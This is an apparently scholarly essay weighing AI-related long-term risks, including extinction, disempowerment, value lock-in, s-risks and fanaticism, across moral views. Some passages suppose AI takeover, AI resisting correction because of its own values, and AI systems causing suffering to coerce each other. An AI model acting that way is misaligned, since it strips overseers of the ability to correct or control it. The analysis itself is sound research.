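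*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on autonomous robots, concludes that full alignment is impossible because people disagree about who should choose the values and which ones to include, values change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode them fully. The paper recommends limiting and justifying the remaining risk, and keeping the assessment of that risk open to revision. This approach works for accidents that people can see, but a moral mistake might never cause anything that looks like an accident.

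Spizzirri proposes letting an AI system's values keep developing through its interactions with people, though nobody yet knows whether this is achievable. The proposal assumes that most of the changes would be improvements, but the values could also get worse, especially if the AI influences the people it learns from.

A long reflection would postpone irreversible decisions, perhaps for a very long time, while humanity worked out what it should do. It requires low existential risk and some way to stop impatient groups from acting first, without giving whoever stops them permanent power. It also assumes that more thought leads to better values, which *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* says the "Better Futures" essays take for granted. Participants in the discussion with Moorhouse disagreed about when to pause AI development. One wanted to pause immediately, so that researchers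 could make AI competent at philosophy before it sped up everything else. Another preferred to pause in two years, when more capable AI might make the pause ten times as useful.

Extrapolated volition, an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, would have AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. It assumes that these wishes would mostly agree. Someone would also have to decide how the AI should predict them, including how much weight to give people's first intuitions and how much their values could change. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect different choices to lead to different values, and suspect that many people would reject what their more reflective selves recommended. A small error in the method could also become permanent.

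Pluralism would share power and resources among people with different moral views. It avoids relying entirely on one answer, but it depends on enforceable agreements and on preventing threats. Some decisions also have to apply to everyone. For example, a society can let its members disagree about whether digital minds matter, but it still has to decide by law whether anyone may own them.

AI that helps people reason about morality could make all of these proposals work better, if it reasons well and people listen to it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* warns that relying on such AI could be a grave error if moral knowledge depends on a moral sense that AI lacks. Moorhouse sees no strong reason why AI couldn't reason about morality as people do.

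MacAskill wants advanced AI to be correctable and to have good values of its own. Such a system might have told the federation's voters that their constitution left someone out, even though they hadn't asked. But strong values could give an AI a reason to resist correction when it disagreed with people, and if those values were slightly wrong, its resistance could make the mistake permanent.

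## Whether outcomes fall into two classes or along a scale

The best-known rule for choosing between outcomes sorts them into only two classes, though few of the outcomes discussed so far have a severity weight of exactly 0 or 1. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, however good or bad it is otherwise. Bostrom had already written in *Astronomical Waste* that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

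Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that the vast size of the future makes it very important to improve the future, but doesn't show that preventing catastrophes is the best way to do that. People might also cause trajectory changes, meaning lasting changes in how good the future is that don't come from changing the chance of existential catastrophe. (Beckstead's own definition is wider and treats a catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change.) For example, the men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different one, and the one they wrote is now hard to change.

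In a reply that Beckstead published with the essay, Bostrom pointed out that getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. But he accepted that the concept is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. It holds that the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or close to some very high value, and that no action can move it anywhere else.

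If Dichotomy is true, every final outcome has a weight close to 0 or 1, relative to the very good futures. A threat model can still have a weight in between, because people may not know which class its outcome belongs to. If a locked-in ideology has a 40 per cent chance of making the future nearly worthless and a 60 per cent chance of leaving it nearly ideal, its weight is 0.4. Someone who accepts Dichotomy can therefore still worry a great deal about lock-in.

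The two sides disagree about outcomes that would destroy a modest part of the future's value. Suppose a badly designed permanent treaty has a probability of 20 per cent and a weight of 0.1, while extinction has a probability of 1 per cent and a weight of 1. The treaty's expected loss is 0.02, twice that of extinction. Rounding the treaty's weight down to zero would remove it from the ranking.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

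MacAskill and Assadi divide the benefit of an action into two parts. They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. *P*ₓ is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens if people take the action, and *K*ₓ is the expected value of the future if they take it and no catastrophe happens. *P*_b and *K*_b are the same quantities for the baseline. A future after a catastrophe counts as zero, so the action's expected value is *P*ₓ × *K*ₓ, and the gain over the baseline is

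$$\Delta EV_x=(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

The term (*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b is the action's existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The term *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b) is its trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

In their main example, advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent worse at all times. If the future without the government is worth 1, then

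$$\Delta EV=(1-0.99)\times 1+1\times(0.95-1)=0.01-0.05=-0.04$$

Maxipok favours creating the government, even though doing so loses about 4 per cent of the future's value. On these figures, the government would be worth having only if the extinction risk were above 5 per cent or the damage were below 1 per cent. The result also depends on the damage lasting, since partial lock-in has a much lower weight than full lock-in.

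Someone who believes in Dichotomy could also question the 5 per cent loss. Perhaps the government would either correct its mistakes eventually and lose almost nothing, or never correct them and lose almost everything. A 5 per cent expected loss would then mean roughly a 5 per cent chance of losing almost everything, which is an existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, the government should also be rejected, because a 5 per cent risk of existential catastrophe is worse than a 1 per cent risk. The example therefore counts against maxipok only if permanent, moderate damage is a realistic possibility.

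### Whether good civilisations converge

Bostrom's reply to Beckstead suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity. An object that comes close enough to a planet goes into orbit or crashes rather than hovering halfway. Similarly, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of what is possible might go on to achieve 90 per cent.

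*Beyond Maxipok*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect outcomes to fall into two classes. People would have to make many decisions correctly to get close to the best future, and they are very unlikely to do so by luck. Great futures would therefore come from a process of reflection that systematically leads to good decisions, and people using such a process would probably get nearly everything right. The process would also tend to last, since the people running it would want their successors to decide at least as well. A narrow target can thus support Dichotomy if societies either aim at it competently or miss it almost completely.

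The essay describes more than two classes of outcome, though. It includes a small chance of hellish futures, which would have severity weights well above 1. It also warns that a flawed process might be just as stable as a good one, for example under a thoughtful dictator who never discovers what is valuable. It therefore adds to maxipok the aim of making humanity more likely to end up with good reflective governance. For now, that means encouraging qualities like truth-seeking and cooperation, because nobody knows enough to commit to a particular design. A follow-up, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, suggests giving higher priority to AI that helps people reflect and cooperate.

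MacAskill and Assadi doubt that convergence is so reliable. They imagine an immortal dictator who has no rivals and so faces no competitive pressure. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments would be persuasive might avoid hearing them, or might irreversibly commit all available resources to some other purpose before hearing them.

Great wealth also wouldn't necessarily turn people's attention to the good. If many people each want to be the richest person in the world, they can go on competing for resources forever, even though someone with that goal has no use for more money after reaching the top.

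A dictator who ignored the good entirely would fit Dichotomy well, because the resulting future would be nearly worthless. A ruler who spent a third of all resources on something excellent and the rest on monuments would fit less easily.

### A ceiling on value

Surviving futures might also be near-best because there is a limit to how good the world can be, and most civilisations that avoid catastrophe would come close to it. One view of this kind, bounded total utilitarianism, gives an outcome *o* the value

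$$V(o)=f\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i(o)\right)$$

Here *v*ᵢ(*o*) is the wellbeing of individual *i*, which is zero for anyone who never exists. The function *f* rises with total wellbeing but never passes an upper limit. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is one such function. If total wellbeing is 2 in a suitable unit, tanh gives a value of 0.96. If it is 1,000, the value is almost exactly 1. Ending up with the smaller future then has a severity weight of only 0.04, although it contains 1/500 as much wellbeing as the larger one.

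Common sense gives some support to a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. Hardly anyone would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. A ceiling also stops tiny chances of enormously good outcomes from outweighing every ordinary consideration.

But this only works if the ceiling is at the right height. If past humans and life on other planets have already brought total wellbeing to 3 units, the world's value is 0.995, and the future can add at most 0.005. Extinction would then hardly matter from a long-term point of view. It also seems odd for the importance of preventing extinction to depend on how happy people were in ancient societies.

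MacAskill and Assadi add that a ceiling may make little practical difference if the universe contains a great many aliens. Humans could then change the total only slightly. A small section of a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so a future with twice as much wellbeing would add about twice as much value.

This defence is harder to maintain for suffering. Suppose the future will be a solar system full of beings in agony, and someone can gamble on a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly or make the number of beings in agony ten times as large. If that larger number is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. Anyone who finds that threshold about right is treating badness as if it keeps growing with size, even if goodness doesn't.

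If the value of good futures has a low upper limit but the badness of bad ones does not, futures no longer fall into two classes, because bad ones can be bad to any degree. Survival may even be worse in expectation than extinction, contrary to what maxipok assumes. About 10^22 star systems are within reach. If one system's worth of happiness nearly reaches the limit on good, a chance of slightly more than one in 10^22 that all the systems will be devoted to suffering outweighs that happiness.

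### Whether the best uses of resources far exceed the rest

Dichotomy could be true even without convergence or a ceiling if one use of resources were vastly better than nearly all the others. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this hypothetical best product "valorium". If only happiness matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most happiness per joule. A civilisation would achieve nearly all the value possible if it made valorium everywhere, and almost none if it made something else. In the essay's exact version, the other worthwhile uses likely to occur produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value from the same resources.

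Some people's reports suggest such large differences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about a few seconds of bliss during epilepsy. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as the next. Research on perception suggests smaller differences. People's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Both could be true if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience but some kinds are far better than others.

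As a test, MacAskill and Assadi ask whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by feeling nothing good or bad for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about a 1,200th of ten years, so anyone who prefers the full ten years apparently doesn't think the best possible experience is 1,200 times better than the best human one.

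This may only show a lack of imagination. An animal can lose its whole chance of reproducing in a few minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, so selection for extreme pain was stronger than selection for extreme joy. Other minds might be capable of much greater happiness. The two authors take no position on the claim, and argue that Dichotomy could be false even if the claim is true.

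### Divided resources and uncertainty

Different groups might control different parts of space, as they would if whoever settled a star system first could keep it. If one group used 30 per cent of all resources to make valorium and the others made nothing of value, the future would be worth 30 per cent of the maximum. Any other percentage would be possible too.

Small changes in who controls what could then matter a lot. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Raising that chance by one percentage point would add 0.3 points of value (0.01 × 30), but raising the valorium makers' share by one percentage point would add 0.9 (0.9 × 1). Yet the second change isn't drastic enough to count as preventing an existential catastrophe.

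*Beyond Maxipok* accepts that divided futures could have intermediate values, but considers this unlikely because groups could trade. A very large number of groups might also restore something like Dichotomy. If a million groups chose their values fairly independently, good and bad choices would average out, and every future without extinction would have about the same total value. The two likely outcomes would then be extinction and that average, which nobody could change much. So the objection is strongest if a few powerful groups divide space between them.

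Uncertainty about Dichotomy also weakens maxipok. In the world-government case, creating the government gains 0.01 if Dichotomy is true and the government belongs safely in the good class, but loses 0.04 if the 5 per cent damage is real. The expected gain and loss are equal when the first possibility has a probability of 80 per cent, so someone who is 70 per cent confident in it should still reject the government.

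That calculation assumes equal stakes on both views. If the truth of Dichotomy would make the best futures ten times as valuable, that possibility would deserve ten times the weight, and someone who was 70 per cent confident should accept the government. MacAskill and Assadi see no reason to think a ceiling on value would raise the stakes in this way. They consider five ways to compare value between moral theories, and none of them implies that the best futures are better with a ceiling than without one.

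For the claim about valorium, two of the five methods do raise the stakes, but it is hard to limit how far they raise them. Suppose someone assigns a 50 per cent probability to the best use being 10 times as good as the others, 5 per cent to it being 1,000 times as good, and 0.5 per cent to it being 100,000 times as good. These possibilities contribute 5, 50 and 500 to the expected value. If the pattern continues, each less likely theory contributes ten times as much as the one before, and the expected value has no limit.

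Another defence of maxipok relies on the wash-out argument that everything short of a catastrophe eventually stops mattering. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this supports a narrower rule of preserving a civilisation that began with humans. AI systems that killed everyone could carry on such a civilisation, so preventing AI takeover would no longer be a priority, a result few supporters of maxipok would want.

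### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill describes the future with two numbers. Surviving, *S*, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing, *F*, is the expected value of the future if that loss doesn't happen, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then roughly

$$EV\approx S\times F$$

If *S* is 80 per cent and *F* is 10 per cent, the future is worth 8 per cent of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making flourishing perfect would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

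The results for other starting points vary widely. The last row describes someone who expects an existential catastrophe but thinks survivors would do quite well.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90 points | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
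| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 20% | 50% | 40 points | 10 points | 0.25 |

There is more to gain from improving whichever is lower, survival (*S*) or flourishing (*F*). Someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely can therefore accept the model and still prioritize preventing takeover.

A list that includes only threats would miss most of the possible gain from flourishing. If the reference future is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, extinction has a severity weight of 1 and reaching the best future has a weight of −9. The case for flourishing rests mainly on those missed improvements, rather than on how bad lock-in would be.

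The model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) counts any outcome within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a failure to survive. It defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. It also assumes that no action people take now changes existential risk in later centuries.

Multiplying *S* by *F* can also overstate the value of preventing a catastrophe, because worlds at high risk of catastrophe may be badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. On average, *F* is 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is badly run. The expected *F* is then 1.9 per cent,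 so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it would be worth if *F* were 10 per cent.

Forethought also mentions an argument in the other direction. If computers can do far more with each calculation than people now realise, AI takeover is more likely, because AI systems could become dangerous suddenly. But the same efficiency would make a good future more valuable, since each unit of computing could produce more of whatever is good.

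### How much anyone can improve flourishing

The gains of 2 and 72 points assume that people solve each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against giving priority to flourishing. On the 80 and 10 per cent figures, work on survival does more good if the share of the survival problem it removes is more than 36 times the share of the flourishing problem that the same effort would remove.

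Setting good rules for AI rights or for settling other star systems may be harder than preparing for or preventing a catastrophe. One country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or pay for alignment research without persuading everybody else, but good rules would probably need laws, and often international agreements. Some people would oppose those laws, since giving AI systems rights might be expensive for their owners. Decisions about distant space may also come so late that AI systems will do most of the thinking, which could make work done now irrelevant. Building a new field takes years, so work on these rules looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

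When few people work on a problem, the next person to join can achieve a lot. Forethought estimates that Americans would be willing to pay more than a trillion dollars in total to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of all being killed, based on the US government's value of roughly $10 million per life. There is no similar demand for using other galaxies well. But Forethought accepts that this lack of interest may also make progress harder, because telling people about a danger they already fear is easier than making them care about something new.

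Forethought guesses that flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Together, these guesses would make flourishing 10 to 1,000 times more important to work on. Yet Forethought concludes only that flourishing has at least a similar priority, and MacAskill isn't confident that it ranks higher. This caution seems right, because the tractability guess could easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The most encouraging precedent for work on flourishing is work on AI takeover, which seemed hopelessly speculative a decade ago and which dozens of organisations now do.

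### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. In his reply to Beckstead, he joked that philosophers can keep weakening a principle until all that remains is "do what is best", which is certainly correct but unhelpful. He also said that maxipok doesn't favour direct methods such as asteroid defence over indirect ones. Better education or political institutions might reduce existential risk more than a project aimed at one danger.

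In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse describes both maxipok and aiming for a great future as shortcuts for maximising expected value. The second can also go wrong, because someone trying to maximise the chance of a great future might concentrate power in a few people and hope they use it well. Maxipok is easier to agree on, since rival governments that disagree about nearly everything else can still agree not to end the world.

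The two shortcuts may often lead to the same work. The Effective Altruism Forum user jackva argues that few projects predictably help with only survival or only the quality of the future. Moorhouse gives the example of preventing a small group from seizing too much power, which looks worthwhile by either shortcut. Maxipok is less reliable for decisions like the world-government case, where greater safety brings a permanent loss, and for work that improves the future without preventing a catastrophe.

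MacAskill and Assadi would replace maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. These would include the governance of space and the rights of digital minds as well as extinction. However, people using this approach would have to estimate how much each decision would change the future's value, which maxipok lets them avoid.

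## How moral views and attitudes to risk change the weights

Two people can agree on every forecast about AI and rank the threats in opposite orders because they disagree about whose welfare counts or how much risk to accept. The table applies four moral views to one example of each outcome. In the extinction example, everyone dies quickly and leaves no successors of value. In the disempowerment example, AI systems run everything and keep living people comfortable, but do nothing worthwhile with the rest of the universe. The lock-in example is the happy federation whose constitution may wrong a trillion AI workers. The recoverable catastrophe example is a pandemic that kills 50 million people.

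| Moral view | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Flawed-value lock-in | Recoverable catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial concern for all future welfare | 1: no future lives happen | Close to 1: a few comfortable people are a tiny part of what was possible | 0.88: the AI workers might have had far better lives | Less than a millionth: nearly all future lives still happen |
| Concern only for people who exist now or will exist anyway | 1: everyone alive loses the rest of their life | About 0: people alive now live comfortably | About 0 for people alive now, but high if the AI workers will exist anyway | 0.006: about one person in 160 dies |
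| Priority to preventing suffering | Below 0: later suffering never happens | Depends on whether the AI systems cause suffering | Highest of the four: a trillion workers may suffer | Slightly above 0: the victims suffer, but on a far smaller scale |
| Self-government valued for its own sake | 1: nobody remains to govern | Close to 1: comfort doesn't make up for the loss | Moderate: citizens vote freely, but their descendants can't undo the constitution | Close to 0, if emergency powers end |

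People who value self-government have to decide how much welfare could compensate for losing it. If welfare and self-government each make up half of a future's value, rule by a kind AI that leaves welfare unchanged has a weight of 0.5. If the AI doubles everyone's welfare, the weight falls to zero. Someone who thinks no amount of welfare can compensate will give AI rule a high weight in both cases.

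### Person-affecting views

A strict person-affecting view counts only people who will exist regardless of what anyone decides. Large changes to a society alter who meets whom and which children they have, so hardly anyone born centuries from now counts. On this view, lock-in matters only if it harms people who are already alive or soon will be. A looser version holds that it doesn't matter whether future people exist, but if they do, their lives should go well. Extinction would kill the people alive today, while a cruel lock-in would harm everyone who ever lives under it, so someone with this looser view could rank lock-in as far worse than extinction.

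Extinction is still terrible on either version. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, the world's population when the paper was written.

But a strict person-affecting view can also make avoiding AI a very severe loss. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence cured ageing, they might have 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who always had a healthy 20-year-old's death rate. Building it immediately would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. Measured against a future of 1,400-year lives, never building superintelligence has a severity weight of 0.97, almost the same as extinction.

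The 97 per cent break-even risk comes from a very simple model and depends on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. Risk aversion has a smaller effect. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and Bostrom takes a typical degree of risk aversion from health economics. With that adjustment, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times, and the break-even risk falls to about 93 per cent.

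In Bostrom's fuller models, which compare launch dates, it is often best to wait for safety research when the risk is high, but usually for less than ten years. Giving priority to the worse off shortens the wait, because old and sick people have the most to lose from delay. The impartial view in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, however, would justify delays of millions of years.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

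S-risks, or suffering risks, are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing s-risks, describes several ways they could arise in its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. A civilisation might run its economy on digital workers who suffer, or simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated animals feel pain. A sadistic dictator might cause suffering deliberately. AI systems in conflict might cause it to put pressure on each other, even if none of them had suffering as a goal in itself.

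An outcome with more bad than good has a severity weight above 1 because it is worse than extinction, which only removes the value of the future. Not every s-risk is that bad overall. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones. If one unhappy life cancels out one happy life, the event has a weight of only one in ten billion.

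Suffering-focused views would give much more weight to a disaster that increases suffering. Some of these views count suffering more heavily than happiness, and others, such as negative utilitarianism, put preventing suffering before everything else. Suppose the reference future contains 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and a disaster would double the suffering. If happiness and suffering count equally, the disaster has a weight of about 0.05. If suffering counts ten times as much, the weight is 1, the same as extinction, and at 19 times it is 19. At 20 times, the reference future has no net value and the scale can't be used. Above 20 times, painless extinction is better than the reference future, and people need another benchmark, such as the total amount of suffering.

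On such views, preventing extinction can do harm, because it makes a large future more likely without making it better. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) examines suffering and extinction together partly because reducing one risk may increase another. These views don't require anyone to work against humanity's survival. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that if some people lobby against space exploration and others lobby for it, their efforts may cancel out, and both sides would do better to compromise.

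A small chance of a terrible future may change a ranking even for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. Suppose extinction has a probability of 2 per cent, and a future a hundred times as bad as the reference future is good has a probability of 0.02 per cent. Measured as losses from the reference future, extinction has a weight of 1 and the terrible future has a weight of 101, so the two expected losses are about equal.

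Critics doubt that the probability is that high. Nobody has direct evidence of s-risks, and most intelligent agents would have goals other than causing suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. But suffering can be a by-product of something people want. Farmers and meat companies kill about 70 billion land animals a year, up from at least 10 billion in 1970, though few of them want the animals to suffer. This precedent makes a future with a lot of suffering more believable. It gives much less support to a weight of 101, since the suffering may be very bad without being a hundred times as bad as everything else is good.

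S-risks also make some alignment research look less useful. Most goals a badly misaligned AI might have don't concern suffering. A nearly aligned AI would have goals that concern what minds feel, and a small mistake could make it pursue the opposite of what its developers intended. A bug at OpenAI had a similar effect on a small scale when it made a language model favor text that people rated badly, which researchers were training it to avoid. A sadist could also use an aligned AI to cause suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, and considers research on cooperation between AI systems a safer choice.

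### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If weights have no upper limit, a terrible enough scenario will rank first however far-fetched it is. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates it with an example about gains. Someone who is about to die has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 99.8 per cent, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket only 0.1 per cent less likely to work, so each seems worth accepting. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

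One way to avoid this is to refuse a swap at some point, even if the devil offers to multiply the years by a trillion instead of ten. The other is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call people who accept every swap reckless and people who refuse one timid, and find both policies hard to defend.

Wilkinson argues for recklessness in *In defence of fanaticism*, partly because people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. For example, jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. But recklessness becomes very strange if infinite value is possible. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that is almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If its people were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything looking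 for infinite value instead of building a utopia.

This problem arises for the most extreme s-risks, and for claims that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point outweighs saving many lives today. A 1 or 2 per cent chance of AI takeover is far too high to raise it.

### The cost of avoiding fanaticism

The simplest response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. The Center for Reducing Suffering considers any choice of cut-off somewhat arbitrary, whether it is one in a million, a billion or a trillion. The result also depends on how finely outcomes are divided. If someone splits AI takeover into a million detailed scenarios, each might fall below the cut-off, although takeover as a whole is likely enough to count.

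Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, which ignores the very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties, when the chance of anything at least that extreme is below the cut-off. This avoids the problem with detailed stories, but it has the odd implication that creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than creating a single good life with a probability just above it.

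A limit on how good or bad an outcome can be also prevents fanaticism. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring someone almost to the limit. One coin toss gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. With the limit, the first toss can be better, because the extra happy years add so little value that the extra second of misery outweighs them.

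Limiting how much value a world can have doesn't even rule out strange long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that past generations were happy too. If the historians are right, the world is already so close to the limit that helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. An action that helps a few people if the historians are wrong could therefore be better than one that helps everyone alive if they are right.

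Risk aversion helps less than one might expect. Someone who treats a one-in-a-thousand chance as one in a million will want a prize a thousand times larger, but will still take the gamble if the prize is large enough. To rule that out, the importance of extra value has to shrink so quickly that the total never passes a limit, which brings back the problem with the coin tosses.

People who are risk-averse about how the world turns out give extra weight to the worst outcomes, so they worry more about a tiny chance of astronomical suffering. To keep that chance from dominating their decisions, they would have to be extremely risk-seeking about bad outcomes, which Beckstead and Thomas find especially implausible.

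Moderate risk aversion can still change an ordinary ranking. Suppose the reference future is worth 100, a locked-in future 50 and extinction 0. If someone judges futures by the square root of their value, the lock-in's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.29, while extinction keeps its weight of 1. A 3 per cent chance of lock-in then goes from being worse than a 1 per cent chance of extinction (0.015 against 0.01) to being slightly less bad (0.009 against 0.01).

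### Averaging across moral views

Someone who isn't sure which moral view is right could average the severity weights that each view implies, counting the more plausible views more heavily. The result depends on how they put the views on a common scale.

Setting the loss from extinction at 1 on every moral view greatly reduces the influence of views that have more at stake. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity but is followed by a full recovery, and a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Someone is 90 per cent confident that only the eight billion people alive today count, and 10 per cent confident in an impartial view on which 10^16 lives are at stake. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 on both views, the expected loss averaged across them is 0.045 for the disaster and 0.01 for extinction, so the disaster ranks first. If one life matters equally on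 both views, the expected loss is 400 million lives for the disaster and about ten trillion for extinction, so extinction ranks first by a factor of 25,000.

Moral theories often have no obvious unit in common. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population. Average utilitarianism forbids this and total utilitarianism requires it, but neither theory determines which violation would be worse.

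The paper tentatively recommends scaling the theories so that their scores have the same variance, a measure of spread, across all the choices a person might face. With only two options, the more plausible view would win. With more, the result can depend on how people count the options. In an example from the book *Moral Uncertainty*, two theories each have a variance of 54 across four options. Splitting one option into two identical ones changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence when rescaling makes the variances equal again. A funder could therefore change a ranking by listing one grant as two.

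The book solves this by giving each option a size, which is divided between the two halves when an option is split. It also tentatively favors comparing only the available options, because nobody can survey every conceivable one. The paper favors a wider comparison, because comparing only the available options can lead to recommending A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Some approaches do without a common scale. Under My Favourite Theory, people follow the view they find most plausible. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its plausibility. But Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that following a favourite theory can lead someone to make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory they take seriously. Equalising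 variance has the same problem.

Fanaticism also returns under moral uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas consider people who treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and never go against a choice that all their theories support. These people must rank options by a weighted sum of the theories' values. If even one theory puts no limit on value, the sum has no limit either, so the slightest confidence in a reckless theory makes them reckless too.

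### Rankings that hold across moral views

On every view in the table except the suffering-focused one, extinction is worse than an equally probable pandemic that kills 50 million people, but the margin varies enormously. The pandemic would have to be about 160 times as probable as extinction to rank equally if only people alive today count, and 200 million times as probable if 10^16 future lives count. A disaster that killed half of humanity would need to be only twice as probable as extinction if only people alive today count. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* therefore argues that putting existential risks ahead of smaller catastrophes may depend on caring about future generations.

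Most moral views hold that vast suffering is bad, even if they differ on what makes a future good. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that this gives people who are unsure about morality a reason to work on s-risks. The opposing argument is that they should first make sure humanity survives, so that later generations can work out what matters. The Center replies that if an s-risk came about, humane values would probably no longer guide events, so later generations might be unable to act on what they learned.

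There is no similar agreement on how extinction compares with disempowerment or lock-in. An AI takeover that kills everyone and then fills the galaxy with suffering minds ranks among the worst outcomes on all four views. But a takeover that kills no one and leaves everyone rich is a disaster for people who value self-government, and may be an improvement for people who care only about the welfare of those alive today.

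## Catastrophes from which recovery is possible

On the impartial view, a pandemic that kills 50 million people has a severity weight of less than a millionth if civilisation recovers. Recovery is less certain after a much larger disaster, or one that leaves a hostile AI running, and even a small chance that civilisation does not recover can account for most of the expected harm.

A catastrophe is recoverable only if civilisation can regain its prospects, meaning its chance of a future as good as the one it could expect before. Survivors needn't rebuild the same institutions or technologies. It helps to consider prospects separately from how many people die and whether civilisation regains capacities such as making steel and running universities. The Black Death killed 30 to 60 per cent of Europeans without ending European civilisation. A war could kill far fewer people and leave most factories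 standing, but put a permanent dictatorship in charge of the most advanced AI.

### Bounded and strict loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish AI disasters by whether people can contain them. In a bounded loss of control, the damage is great but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at high cost. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Stix and colleagues don't count events that do less than about $1.4 billion of damage as loss of control.

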